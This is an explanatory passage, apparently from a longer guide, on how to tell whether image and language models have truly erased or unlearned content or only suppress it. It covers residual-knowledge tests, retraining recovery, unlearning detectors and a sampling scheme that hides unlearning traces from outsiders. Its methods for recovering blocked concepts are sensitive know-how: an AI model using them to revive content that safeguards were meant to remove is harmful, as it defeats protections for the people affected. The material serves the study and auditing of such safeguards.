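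| Pictures drawn for "English springer" | Original model | After removal | After avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English springers | 83% | 0% | 1% |
| Other spaniels | 17% | 95% | 1% |
| Everything else | 1% | 5% | 98% |

(The first column adds up to 101% because of rounding.) So if erasure works by removal, the model should draw a consistent substitute closely related to the target, and if it works by avoidance, the model should draw varied pictures like those it draws without a prompt.

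### Measuring the substitutes

In a shorter workshop paper, *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues tested this prediction on four methods: gradient ascent, task vectors and two versions of ESD. ESD-x changes only the layers that link words to regions of the picture, while ESD-u changes the image-forming network more broadly. They increased the strength of each edit from 0% to 100% and generated 25 pictures of each concept.

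They converted every picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with the image-recognition model CLIP. For the embeddings e₁ to e₂₅, with average m, they calculated

distance = |m − m₀|

spread = (|e₁ − m| + |e₂ − m| + … + |e₂₅ − m|) / 25

where m₀ is the average embedding of the original model's pictures of the concept. The distance shows how far the substitute has moved from the concept, and the spread shows how much the substitutes differ from one another.

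With gradient ascent, the distance from the concept rose fairly steadily while the spread stayed small, so the pictures moved away together and settled on something else. After the researchers erased the concept of English springers, for example, the model kept drawing one distinctive kind of dog. With both versions of ESD, most of the movement came early and the pictures became more varied. The published study also describes gradual change under gradient ascent and task vectors and more abrupt change under ESD.

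Task vectors fit the prediction less well. Images from models edited with them also became more varied as the edit got stronger, though less so than with ESD. Lu and colleagues group the method with gradient ascent because it tended to settle on a consistent alternative, but the variety of its images falls between the two groups.

The workshop paper calls these alternatives "memory sinks" and argues that they already existed in the original model. For four erased concepts, the researchers looked for an input that would make the original model draw the alternative. They then scored how far the original and edited models' pictures were from that alternative, where lower is closer. For the alternative to English springers, the original model scored 2.58 and the edited model scored 6.81. The original model also came closer for Van Gogh's style and garbage trucks, but the edited model came slightly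 closer for the style of the painter Thomas Kinkade.

This shows that the original model could draw the alternatives, but not that it was especially likely to. Researchers developed the search technique to let users personalise a generator with their own pictures, so it can find inputs for subjects the model has no word for. Running the same search for several arbitrary dog breeds would show whether the alternatives were special.

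### How the substitutes compare with other tests

The published study covers seven erasure methods and 13 concepts. The concepts are ten objects, including churches, golf balls and parachutes, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. The models drew more than 100,000 pictures in total. Besides asking for each concept by name, Lu and colleagues ran several tests for residual knowledge. In one, the original model began a picture of the concept and the edited model finished it. These are the shares of pictures in which a classifier recognised the requested object, leaving out the styles:

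| Method | Ordinary prompt | Original did first 5 of 50 steps | Original did first 10 of 50 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-form editing (UCE) | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| Repeated closed-form editing (RECE) | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
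| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful when users ask for the concept by name. But when the original model ran only the first five steps, the first four edited models completed the concept in about a third or more of the pictures. The picture is still mostly noise after five steps, so these models must still have been able to detect a faint beginning of the concept and finish it. The gradient-ascent and task-vector models almost never completed the concept from the same starting points.

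The methods that resisted this test best also did the most damage to the model's ability to draw unrelated concepts. The gradient-ascent model drew 52.2% of these correctly, compared with 75.0% for the model changed by closed-form editing. The study gives no figure for the original model, so it is unknown how much either method lowered accuracy.

General damage doesn't explain gradient ascent's 1.1%, however. On unrelated concepts, the gradient ascent model succeeded about 70% as often as the closed-form editing model (52.2 / 75.0). If it had become equally worse at drawing everything, it should have completed the erased concept in about 30% of pictures (0.70 × 42.7%).

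Another test was much less clear. When the edited models filled in a missing square in a picture of an erased object, the classifier recognised the object in 61.7% to 69.1% of cases for all seven methods, against 77.7% for the original model. The square covered only about a fifth of the picture, so if the classifier was given the whole picture, it may often have recognised a church from the part the model hadn't drawn.

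STEREO alternates between searching for surviving traces of a concept and erasing them, and its results don't fit clearly into either group. It resisted five steps of help nearly as well as task vectors did, but after ten steps the concept appeared in 21.2% of pictures. Lu and colleagues accept that the division between avoidance and removal isn't absolute, and conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance.

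These tests agree with the substitutes, which is suggestive, but only four methods were compared. The two methods with the most consistent substitutes also resisted best, which would happen by chance one time in six.

### Why a consistent substitute does not show removal

Redirection to a fixed anchor also produces consistent substitutes. In the invented example above, suppose a developer redirects "English springer" to other spaniels by swapping the factors of 1,000 and 200. The model would then draw other spaniels 83% of the time, compared with 95% after removal, although it could still draw springers. An image of another spaniel therefore favours removal over redirection by a ratio of only 95 to 83.

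Lu and colleagues didn't test this possibility. Gradient ascent, task vectors and ESD don't redirect the model to a chosen concept, and for closed-form editing, which can, the researchers used an empty prompt as the anchor. They therefore compared removal with avoidance that doesn't steer the model toward any particular concept. A version of closed-form editing that redirected springers to Clumber spaniels would probably have had a small spread and still failed the test with pictures begun by the original model.

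The workshop paper offers another explanation for the difference in resistance. It describes gradient ascent and task vectors as learning from pictures of the concept rather than from its name, while ESD changes the response to a particular prompt. An edit tied to a prompt may leave the model able to produce the concept in other ways. The distinction isn't entirely clear-cut, because the paper also states that gradient ascent trained on pictures together with their prompts.

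### A worked comparison

To learn more from a substitute, an investigator can compare it with the suspected anchor, the target's nearest relative and the pictures that the same model draws without a prompt. Suppose three generators never draw a garbage truck when asked for one. The investigator suspects that the developers used "bicycle" as the anchor and decides in advance that moving vans are the nearest relative. Collecting 25 pictures for each comparison might give these distances between the average embeddings (invented numbers):

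| Measure | Generator A | Generator B | Generator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to bicycles | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Distance to moving vans | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Distance to unprompted pictures | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Spread | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.40 |

Generator B consistently draws bicycles when prompted for a garbage truck. That would be strange if the model simply substituted the nearest likely object. Redirection is a much better explanation, though rewriting the prompt from "garbage truck" to "bicycle" would produce the same images without any change to the model.

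Generator C draws roughly what it draws without a prompt, which is what ESD and closed-form editing with an empty anchor should produce. A model that never learned the words "garbage truck" might do the same. How much the images vary matters here because the average of many different pictures can be close to something that none of them shows.

Generator A's moving vans are the hardest to interpret. Suppose removal would lead to moving vans in 60% of cases and deliberate redirection in 30%, since developers can choose other anchors. If redirection was four times as probable as removal beforehand, the odds of removal against redirection are now

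(1/4) × (60/30) = 1/2

so redirection is still twice as likely. If the investigator had suspected moving vans as the anchor from the beginning, the first two comparisons would have been the same and couldn't have separated the explanations at all.

Pictures of related concepts can give some evidence of whether a concept was removed or redirected. Lu and colleagues observed that destructive methods harm related concepts more, while Bui and colleagues found that redirecting a concept to a close relative does relatively little harm. If Generator A also draws fire engines and ambulances badly, removal is more likely. The investigator should check that a similar unedited generator draws them well, since some concepts, such as the oboe, were never drawn reliably.

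Before looking at the substitute images, the investigator also has to choose the concept most closely related to the erased one. Otherwise, almost any vehicle that appears in place of a garbage truck can seem like the obvious closest match.

### Surviving types and misplaced colours

A substitute can also contain part of the blocked concept. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, looked for such cases using 79 everyday objects in 11 categories. They combined each object with sizes, colours and materials to make 64 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car". They tested six erasure methods, including ESD and closed-form editing. Each model generated four pictures for each of the 5,056 prompts, or 20,224 in total.

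CLIP still recognised the erased concept in 23% to 34% of the pictures that should have lacked it, compared with 93% for the unedited model. Lu and colleagues found rates of only 5% or less for plain prompts. The studies used different objects and classifiers, but the detailed prompts probably account for much of the difference. For example, a model that no longer drew a bird for "bird" might still draw one for "red bird".

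Erasing a broad category was even less reliable. After the researchers erased a category such as "vehicle", members of it such as cars still appeared in more than 80% of cases across six categories. If a generator still draws a car when prompted with "car", it can evidently still draw vehicles, and the edit changed only its response to the word "vehicle".

Yet the same methods damaged concepts they should have left alone. The unedited model drew these correctly 92% of the time and the edited ones between 53% and 67%. Accuracy fell most for the concepts closest to the target. The overlap formula for closed-form editing may explain both problems. An edit to "vehicle" moves "car" only as far as the two overlap, which may be too little to erase cars but enough to spoil some images of them.

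An attribute can also remain in an image after its object is erased. Saha and colleagues prompted the models with the erased object alongside another one, as in "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant". After they erased "couch", the plant was sometimes blue. They call this attribute leakage and report that it increased after erasure, with figures between 17.13% and 26.08% depending on the method.

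A blue plant in a picture with no couch shows that the word "blue" still affected the picture. This makes it unlikely that a filter rejected the whole prompt or that a rewriting program deleted the phrase "blue couch". It is little evidence of whether the model can still draw couches, because the model can get the colour from the word "blue" alone. Ordinary diffusion models also put colours on the wrong objects, so the investigator needs to know how often the unedited model, or a similar one, draws blue plants for the same prompt.

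Erasing a concept can also make a model lose an attribute of related objects. When Saha and colleagues erased "red car", the edit affected pictures of red buses too. A model that no longer connects "red" with vehicles may produce a green bus when a user asks for a red one. If it has lost buses as well, the picture may contain no bus. One of the study's automatic checks asked another model whether the whole concept was present, but the answer to "Is there a red bus in the image?" is no in both cases. An investigator should therefore ask about the object and the colour separately.

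Sometimes the substitute isn't a recognisable object. In *SDErasure*, Miao, Fang and colleagues observe that pictures of erased concepts often look aberrant, and blame methods that treat every concept the same way. *Set You Straight* (2025) describes a possible cause. In an ordinary diffusion model, each step moves the picture towards something more likely. Training a model to avoid a concept changes those steps, so they no longer lead accurately towards likely pictures. The picture may then end up between a springer and some other dog. A distorted dog could therefore come from redirection that didn't quite reach its anchor or from damaged knowledge of dogs.

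### Specifying the replacement picture

Most erasure methods specify the replacement in words, or don't specify it at all. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies it with pictures. Each image that contains the concept is edited into a counterpart that lacks it but is otherwise as similar as possible. A painting in Van Gogh's style becomes a realistic picture of the same scene. A photograph of Taylor Swift keeps its pose, lighting and background but gets the face of an invented person, and a naked figure gets clothes.

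The method then calculates which noise prediction would turn the original image into the counterpart. At each stage of training,

noisy image = α · source + σ · noise

where α and σ set the proportions of picture and noise. (The program works with compressed versions of the pictures.) A given prediction implies that the clean picture is

(noisy image − σ · prediction) / α

Setting this equal to the counterpart and solving for the prediction gives

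prediction = noise + (α/σ) · (source − counterpart)

The second term contains only the difference between the two pictures, so it is zero wherever they are identical, such as in the unedited background of a portrait. In those areas, the model should predict the real noise as usual.

Xiang and colleagues train the model to make this prediction both with the source image's prompt and without any prompt. ESD's objective covers only the prompted prediction, so the model may still be able to draw the concept in other ways. Xiang and colleagues also add a term that keeps the model's predictions for the counterparts close to the original model's.

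The method was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Van Gogh's style (1,000 pairs of pictures), Taylor Swift (50 pairs) and nudity (109 pairs). The original model produced a recognisable Van Gogh style for 76% of ordinary prompts, and the edited model never did. Seven tests designed to recover the erased concept also found no trace of the style. The highest recovery rates for the other two concepts were 8% for Taylor Swift and 0.1% for nudity.

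One of the seven tests, which doesn't depend on prompts, recovered Van Gogh's style in 60% of cases after ESD and 46% after STEREO, but never after VisualErase. VisualErase lowered general picture quality only slightly. On a standard measure where lower is better, the model scored 14.7 after VisualErase, compared with 14.0 for the original and 15.8 after STEREO.

These results make substitutes harder to use as evidence. A VisualErase model has a replacement that its developer chose, as in redirection, but it also resists tests for residual knowledge, as in removal. The replacement should be consistent in style but varied in subject, since realism always replaces the Van Gogh style while the scene follows the source picture. CLIP embeddings of whole pictures might therefore have a large spread, and an investigator who measured only the spread could mistake the result for ESD's kind of avoidance.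 Measuring style and subject separately would help distinguish the two.

The workshop paper by Lu and colleagues left open whether a method that relies on prompts could remove a concept from a model. VisualErase suggests that it can if the training also covers generation without a prompt, although the evidence so far comes from one style, one celebrity and nudity. Further training can sometimes bring an erased concept back, and none of the seven tests retrains the model.

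## Testing whether outputs identify the block

Investigators who diagnose a block in a commercial service rarely find out whether they were right. To learn how reliable their methods are, they have to test them on models whose blocks are already known.

### A blind test

Suppose a colleague prepares four versions of an open model. One runs behind a filter, another has been trained to refuse a certain subject, a third has unlearned the subject, and the last is unchanged. The colleague collects outputs from all four and removes the labels. The investigator codes the outputs, gives each possible block a probability, and only then learns which version produced each output.

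The unchanged version shows how often the investigator reports a block where there is none. The test also needs many models of each kind, made by different methods, because an investigator who practises on a single model may learn only its quirks. Some of the methods should be new to the investigator, since a company may well use an unpublished one.

Simply counting correct diagnoses would reward a lucky guess as much as a well-founded conclusion. A fairer score is

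−log(probability given to the true block)

where lower is better. An investigator who gave the true block a probability of 40% scores 0.92, and one who gave it 5% scores 3.00. Giving all four possibilities 25% would always score 1.39, so an investigator whose average is higher than that would do better to ignore the outputs.

Such tests also provide the likelihoods used in the rule of inference. If 16 of 20 models with a given block repeat the same sentence, the probability of identical wording under that block is about 0.8.

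### Recognising an unlearned model

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, ran a simpler test with only two labels, original and unlearned. They report that a classifier told the two apart with over 90% accuracy, even when the prompts were unrelated to the unlearned subject.

According to *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, a summary of the study on the website Papernotes, the researchers made four open models unlearn hazardous knowledge with NPO, which makes the right answers less likely, or RMU, which scrambles the activations. They trained a small neural network to classify whether a reply came from the original model or the unlearned one. One version of the classifier used the text of the reply, and another used the activations from which the model calculates its token scores.

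NPO was easy to detect. For the smallest model, Zephyr-7B, the text classifier was right 99–100% of the time on every kind of prompt, which Papernotes attributes to the general damage that NPO does. RMU was much harder to detect from text. Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists these accuracies for general-knowledge questions, where guessing would be right about half the time:

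| Model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7 billion | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 76.9% |
| Yi | 34 billion | 95.8% |

Only one of the four figures exceeds 90%. For RMU, the headline figure therefore depends mostly on reading the model's activations, which gave accuracies generally above 90% on unrelated prompts. Users of a commercial service can't access the activations.

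Chen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models. The largest and smallest of the four models fit this pattern, but Qwen was slightly harder to classify than Llama, which is smaller. The four models also come from different developers.

The result for Yi is still remarkable, because a person would probably not have noticed a difference between the two versions. When asked which of several methods were spatial clustering algorithms, both answered correctly and gave a sensible explanation. The classifier must have detected small differences in style or wording.

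Detection also depended on the classifier's training examples. With examples from both hazardous and general questions, the text classifier for Llama was right 93% of the time on hazardous questions and 79% on general ones. When it was trained on hazardous questions alone, its accuracy was 95% on those and 52% on general ones, which is close to guessing. An investigator who wants to detect unlearning from ordinary conversations therefore needs training examples from ordinary conversations with models known to be unlearned.

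A classifier trained on one model may also fail on another. A poster by Chen and colleagues reports that classifiers that read activations generalise strongly between models. Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on Llama-3.1-8B (test)* lists four results for Llama: 99.6%, 82.5%, 75.3% and 75.0%. The highest presumably belongs to the classifier trained on Llama. If so, the classifiers trained on other models scored 17 to 25 percentage points lower. Papernotes also reports that the classifier trained on Llama did poorly on the other models.

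Even an accuracy of 79% is less useful than it sounds if unlearned models are rare. Suppose one commercial model in 20 has unlearned something, and the classifier is right 79% of the time for both kinds of model. The probability that a flagged reply comes from an unlearned model is then

(0.05 × 0.79) / (0.05 × 0.79 + 0.95 × 0.21) ≈ 17%

Classifying more replies would help if the classifier had trained on that model. In that case, a majority verdict on 11 replies to randomly chosen prompts would be right about 98% of the time. But with a model it hadn't trained on, most of the errors might favor the same wrong answer, and more replies would then only make that answer look more certain.

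### Changed, but how?

A classifier whose only labels are "original" and "unlearned" can't identify the kind of block. It would have to assign one of those labels even to a model that had undergone refusal training or been damaged by careless compression. If it detects NPO by the general damage, it might well label any damaged model "unlearned". Testing for this requires models changed in other ways, with labels of their own.

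Access to the activations can help narrow down the blocking method. According to Papernotes, NPO visibly shifted the activations in the final layer. RMU left a simple shift in the earlier layers whose weights it had changed, but not in the final layer.

Working out which subject a model has unlearned is a separate problem. Once Chen and colleagues knew that a model had unlearned something, they could use statistics of its token probabilities to tell whether a given item belonged to the forgotten data, with more than 70% accuracy. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, using 258 models and four unlearning methods, and identified the forgotten item with up to 99% accuracy.

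That result requires access to the weights. *FUMA*, another version of the same study by Mou, Deepak and colleagues, also tested what a reader could learn from replies alone. Each model was a copy of Llama 2 7B that had unlearned one question and its answer. GPT-4 received a model's answers to five questions and had to pick the question that the model had unlearned. It succeeded 22.5% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

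With about a hundred models, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The replies may still contain a little information. When all five questions concerned the same topic, GPT-4's top two choices included the right one 52% of the time, compared with 40% expected by chance. The unlearned models still gave plausible answers, so their replies usually contained no obvious clue.

The 99% figure also depends on measuring the changes made by unlearning separately. The researchers' best test could do this because they had stored those changes in a small set of added weights. A similar test that didn't measure them separately was right about 40% of the time.

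Access to the original model helped a lot, even without examining the weights. A test based on how well the unlearned model predicted each text did no better than chance, at 20%. Subtracting the original model's result raised this to 49%, because some questions are harder for any model to predict and the subtraction removes that difference.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to compare two models without deciding in advance what to look for. Both models answer the same prompts. A language model reads about 20 pairs of replies to related prompts and describes a difference between the two models' replies. Another language model then scores new replies by how well they fit the description, without being told which model wrote them. The AUC is the probability that a random reply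 from the model the description is meant to fit scores higher than a random reply from the other model, so 0.5 means the description doesn't help tell their replies apart.

The method worked very well on large differences. Pope and colleagues instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt each of 36 personas in turn. In every run, at least one description identified the persona from prompts about other traits, and the descriptions that passed the statistical test had an average AUC of 0.94.

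It found far less when it compared Llama 2 7B with a version that had unlearned Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, none of the 135 proposed differences passed the test. On prompts that mostly ask the model to complete facts about people and things, about 10 of 50 did, with an average AUC of 0.59 and a maximum of 0.644. The unlearned model left more blanks, made more factual mistakes and wrote vaguer answers. Nobody could infer from these side effects that the missing subject was Harry Potter, or even that the cause was unlearning. The researchers hadn't designed the prompts around Harry Potter, so questions about Hogwarts might have revealed much more.

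Editing a model's facts, a different kind of change, did leave clues to the subject of the edits. Pope and colleagues edited ten facts in a Llama 3 model, at least one of which involved Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model then brought up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in unrelated replies and often described entertainers as politicians, so an investigator who had never seen the list of edits could have guessed part of it.

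### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a service sends the same sentence in reply to 20 different requests about a blocked subject. The investigator considers three blocks equally likely: a filter, refusal training, and unlearning with a fixed reply. In earlier tests with 20 known models of each kind, identical wording occurred with 19 of the filters, 4 of the models with refusal training and 16 of the unlearned models. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The likelihoods are therefore 0.95, 0.2 and 0.8, and because the blocks were equally probable beforehand, each one's new probability is its share of the total:

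filter: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 49%

refusal training: 0.2 / 1.95 ≈ 10%

unlearning: 0.8 / 1.95 ≈ 41%

Refusal training is now unlikely, but the observation barely distinguishes between the other two. The filter's small lead may not be real, because identical wording in 16 out of 20 models is plausible for any block with a true rate between about 58% and 92%.

More requests on the same subject won't help, so the investigator asks about neighbouring subjects. Models that have learned a fixed reply sometimes produce pieces of it there, as Singh and colleagues found with "No idea". Suppose the service does produce such fragments, and that this happens with 2% of filters, 10% of models with refusal training and 50% of unlearned models. Multiplying the likelihoods gives

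filter: 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019

refusal training: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

unlearning: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

and unlearning now has a probability of 91%. If the investigator had found no fragments, the likelihoods for the second observation would have been 0.98, 0.9 and 0.5, and the filter would have risen to 62%.

But 91% is too high. Multiplying the two likelihoods assumes that, for a given block, identical wording makes fragments no more or less likely. Most models with refusal training vary their wording, and the few that don't have probably learned one exact sentence. Those few are also the most likely to produce fragments of it. The correct product is

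P(wording | block) × P(fragments | block, wording)

Suppose that 40% of models with refusal training and identical wording produce fragments, rather than 10%, while the other two figures stay the same. The likelihood for refusal training is then 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

| Block | Before | After identical wording | After fragments, assuming independence | After fragments, allowing for dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
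| Filter | 33% | 49% | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal training | 33% | 10% | 5% | 16% |
| Unlearning with a fixed reply | 33% | 41% | 91% | 80% |

Unlearning is still the best explanation, but the chance that it is wrong has more than doubled, from 9% to 20%.

The error can be much larger when the observations are nearly the same. Suppose the investigator sends ten batches of 20 requests on the blocked subject, gets the same sentence every time, and counts each batch as new evidence. The likelihoods become 0.95¹⁰, 0.2¹⁰ and 0.8¹⁰, and the filter's probability rises to 85%. After the first batch, though, the same sentence was almost certain to come back whatever the block was, so the other nine batches should have left that probability close to 49%.

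These percentages also assume that the list includes the true cause, and the investigator could not tell from the outputs if it were missing. For example, an operator could have instructed the model in the system prompt to answer with one exact sentence. If the investigator gives this explanation the same initial probability as the others and a likelihood of 0.7, the first observation yields 36% for the filter, 8% for refusal training, 30% for unlearning and 26% for the instruction.

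### Evidence from inside the model

Some differences between models don't show up in ordinary outputs. For example, if a model that has lost a fact and a model that hides it give every reply with the same probability, the likelihood ratio is always 1. An investigator who has the weights can still look for a difference in the activations.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's activations for the same text before and after unlearning. The activations stayed very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers, with a slightly larger change for Chinese, and diverged sharply only near the end. The paper concludes that unlearning mostly changed how the model produces its output and left its representation of the sensitive knowledge largely intact.

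That is a reasonable interpretation, but overall similarity is an indirect measure of whether a particular fact survives. One fact may account for a tiny part of the activations, so they could stay almost the same even if the model had lost that fact. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes a more specific check, based on the reasoning that if unlearning only hides knowledge behind refusals, disabling refusals should raise the model's multiple-choice scores.

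Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, give a clearer example of what internal evidence can add. They made the open model Yi-6B process 100 unlearning requests in a row, using gradient ascent at three strengths. They then measured how far the activations had moved. For each layer, they placed the activations on a plane defined by the two directions in which the original model's activations varied most. If p is a layer's position on this plane after unlearning and p₀ its original position, the measure is

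average over all layers of |p − p₀|

The table shows this distance together with the model's accuracy on the texts it was supposed to forget, which was 78.9% at the start.

| Strength of unlearning | Accuracy after unlearning | Distance moved | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% |
| Middle | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% |
| Highest | about 0% | 133.2 | 2.1% |

All three models performed terribly after unlearning, and their accuracy also collapsed on texts they should have retained, so their outputs made all three seem ruined. The models could be told apart before any retraining by how far each had moved, and only the one that had moved a long way failed to recover when retrained.

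Xu and colleagues report similar patterns for other models and methods, but note that no threshold is universal. Ten units may mean something different in another model. The measure also requires the original model, which the developer of a commercial service has but outsiders usually don't.

### Content that returns after retraining

Retraining is a more direct test of whether blocked content is gone. In most cases that Xu and colleagues studied, a small amount of further training brought performance on the forgotten material back to about its original level, which they call reversible forgetting. When a model did lose the material permanently, it had usually lost its general abilities as well.

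Image generators behave similarly. Liu and Zhang's *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) examined ten objects and five artistic styles after erasure by ESD or closed-form editing. A classifier recognised the requested object in 75% of the original model's pictures and in 0.5% after ESD. Two kinds of light retraining raised this to 77% and 47%. After closed-form editing the rate was 11%, and the two kinds of retraining raised it to 49% and 58%. Liu and Zhang conclude that the methods mostly suppress a concept rather than remove the ability to draw it.

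One objection is that the retraining may have taught the concept again. The objection is strong here because one of the two retraining methods uses a technique developed to teach a generator new subjects from a few pictures. That method might have worked even on a generator that had never drawn a French horn.

Some of the results support the objection. The original model scored 0.23 for Caravaggio's style, but the ESD model scored 0.97 after this retraining. Retraining can't have produced such an increase just by uncovering what was already there, so it must have added something, unless the score measures more than the style. The same kind of retraining could also have the opposite effect. It reduced the share of pictures with recognisable golf balls from 68.5% after closed-form editing to 15%.

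The objection also applies to much of the evidence on language models. Xu and colleagues did most of their retraining on the forgotten texts. In some cases the model ended up more accurate on these texts than it had been originally (84% compared with 79%), so at least the gain above its original accuracy was new.

The control is to give the same retraining to a model that never learned the content. Suppose a blocked model's score rises from 5% to 70%, while the score of a similar model that never knew the subject rises from 5% to 25% (invented numbers). Teaching can then explain about 20 points of the rise, and the remaining

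(70 − 5) − (25 − 5) = 45 points

suggest that the blocked model still had something to build on. If both models had reached 70%, the retraining would be no evidence of residual knowledge. Liu and Zhang didn't include such a control. The models that Rathi and Radford trained without medical texts could serve as one for medicine, provided that the blocked model was otherwise similar.

The investigator can also retrain the model on material that doesn't contain the blocked content, as Singh and colleagues did with unrelated questions. Recovering facts this way is better evidence of residual knowledge than recovering more of them by training on the forgotten facts. The investigator should still check the model's general ability, since unrelated training might just repair a model that had become bad at answering anything.

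Xu and colleagues used an unlearning method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forgotten texts fell to 28%, and retraining on unrelated data raised it only to 32%. Although the method is fairly targeted, it also lowered the model's accuracy on other texts by 14 percentage points. The researchers call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible", but more retraining, or a different kind, might have brought the material back.

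### Blocks behind other blocks

Each diagnosis so far is based on the assumption that there is only one block. If a filter answers every request about a subject, the investigator may identify the filter but learns nothing about any other block behind it.

If a filter misses some requests, the investigator will occasionally see the model's own replies. With a filter that catches 98% of requests, the investigator needs to send about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such reply. These replies aren't a random sample, because they come only from requests the filter missed. The model may also have failed to recognise those requests, so an ordinary answer to one of them doesn't prove that the model has no block of its own.

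Removing the outer block is more informative where the service allows it, as with most of Gemini's filters, because any blocking that remains must have another cause.

An outer block can also hide traces of unlearning on purpose. Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, developed a system for companies that want to show a user that they have honoured a request to delete data. It keeps both the original model and the unlearned one. For each reply, it calculates

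G = average over the reply's tokens of [log p₀(token) − log pᵤ(token)]

where p₀ is the probability under the original model and pᵤ the probability under the unlearned one. G is large when a reply contains something that the original model finds likely and the unlearned model doesn't.

The system asks the original model for a draft and computes G. If G is below a threshold, the user gets the draft. Otherwise, the system discards it and asks for another, preventing the original model from using the rejected draft's content words. For some unlearning methods, the researchers first trained the unlearned model further to widen the gap. This extra training made the unlearning easier for outsiders to detect, but the sampling step then concealed it.

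Tiwary and colleagues tested the system with eleven unlearning methods. Outsiders compared replies about the deleted data with other replies. They found about as little difference as with a model that had never been trained on the data. The company could still see a clear difference because it had both models and could calculate G.

The company's evidence, a large G, shows only that the unlearned model has become less likely to reproduce the data. The replies come from the original model, which retains all of the data, and only the sampling step keeps it out of the replies. An outsider who saw normal, fluent replies without the data might wrongly conclude that the model had never learned it.
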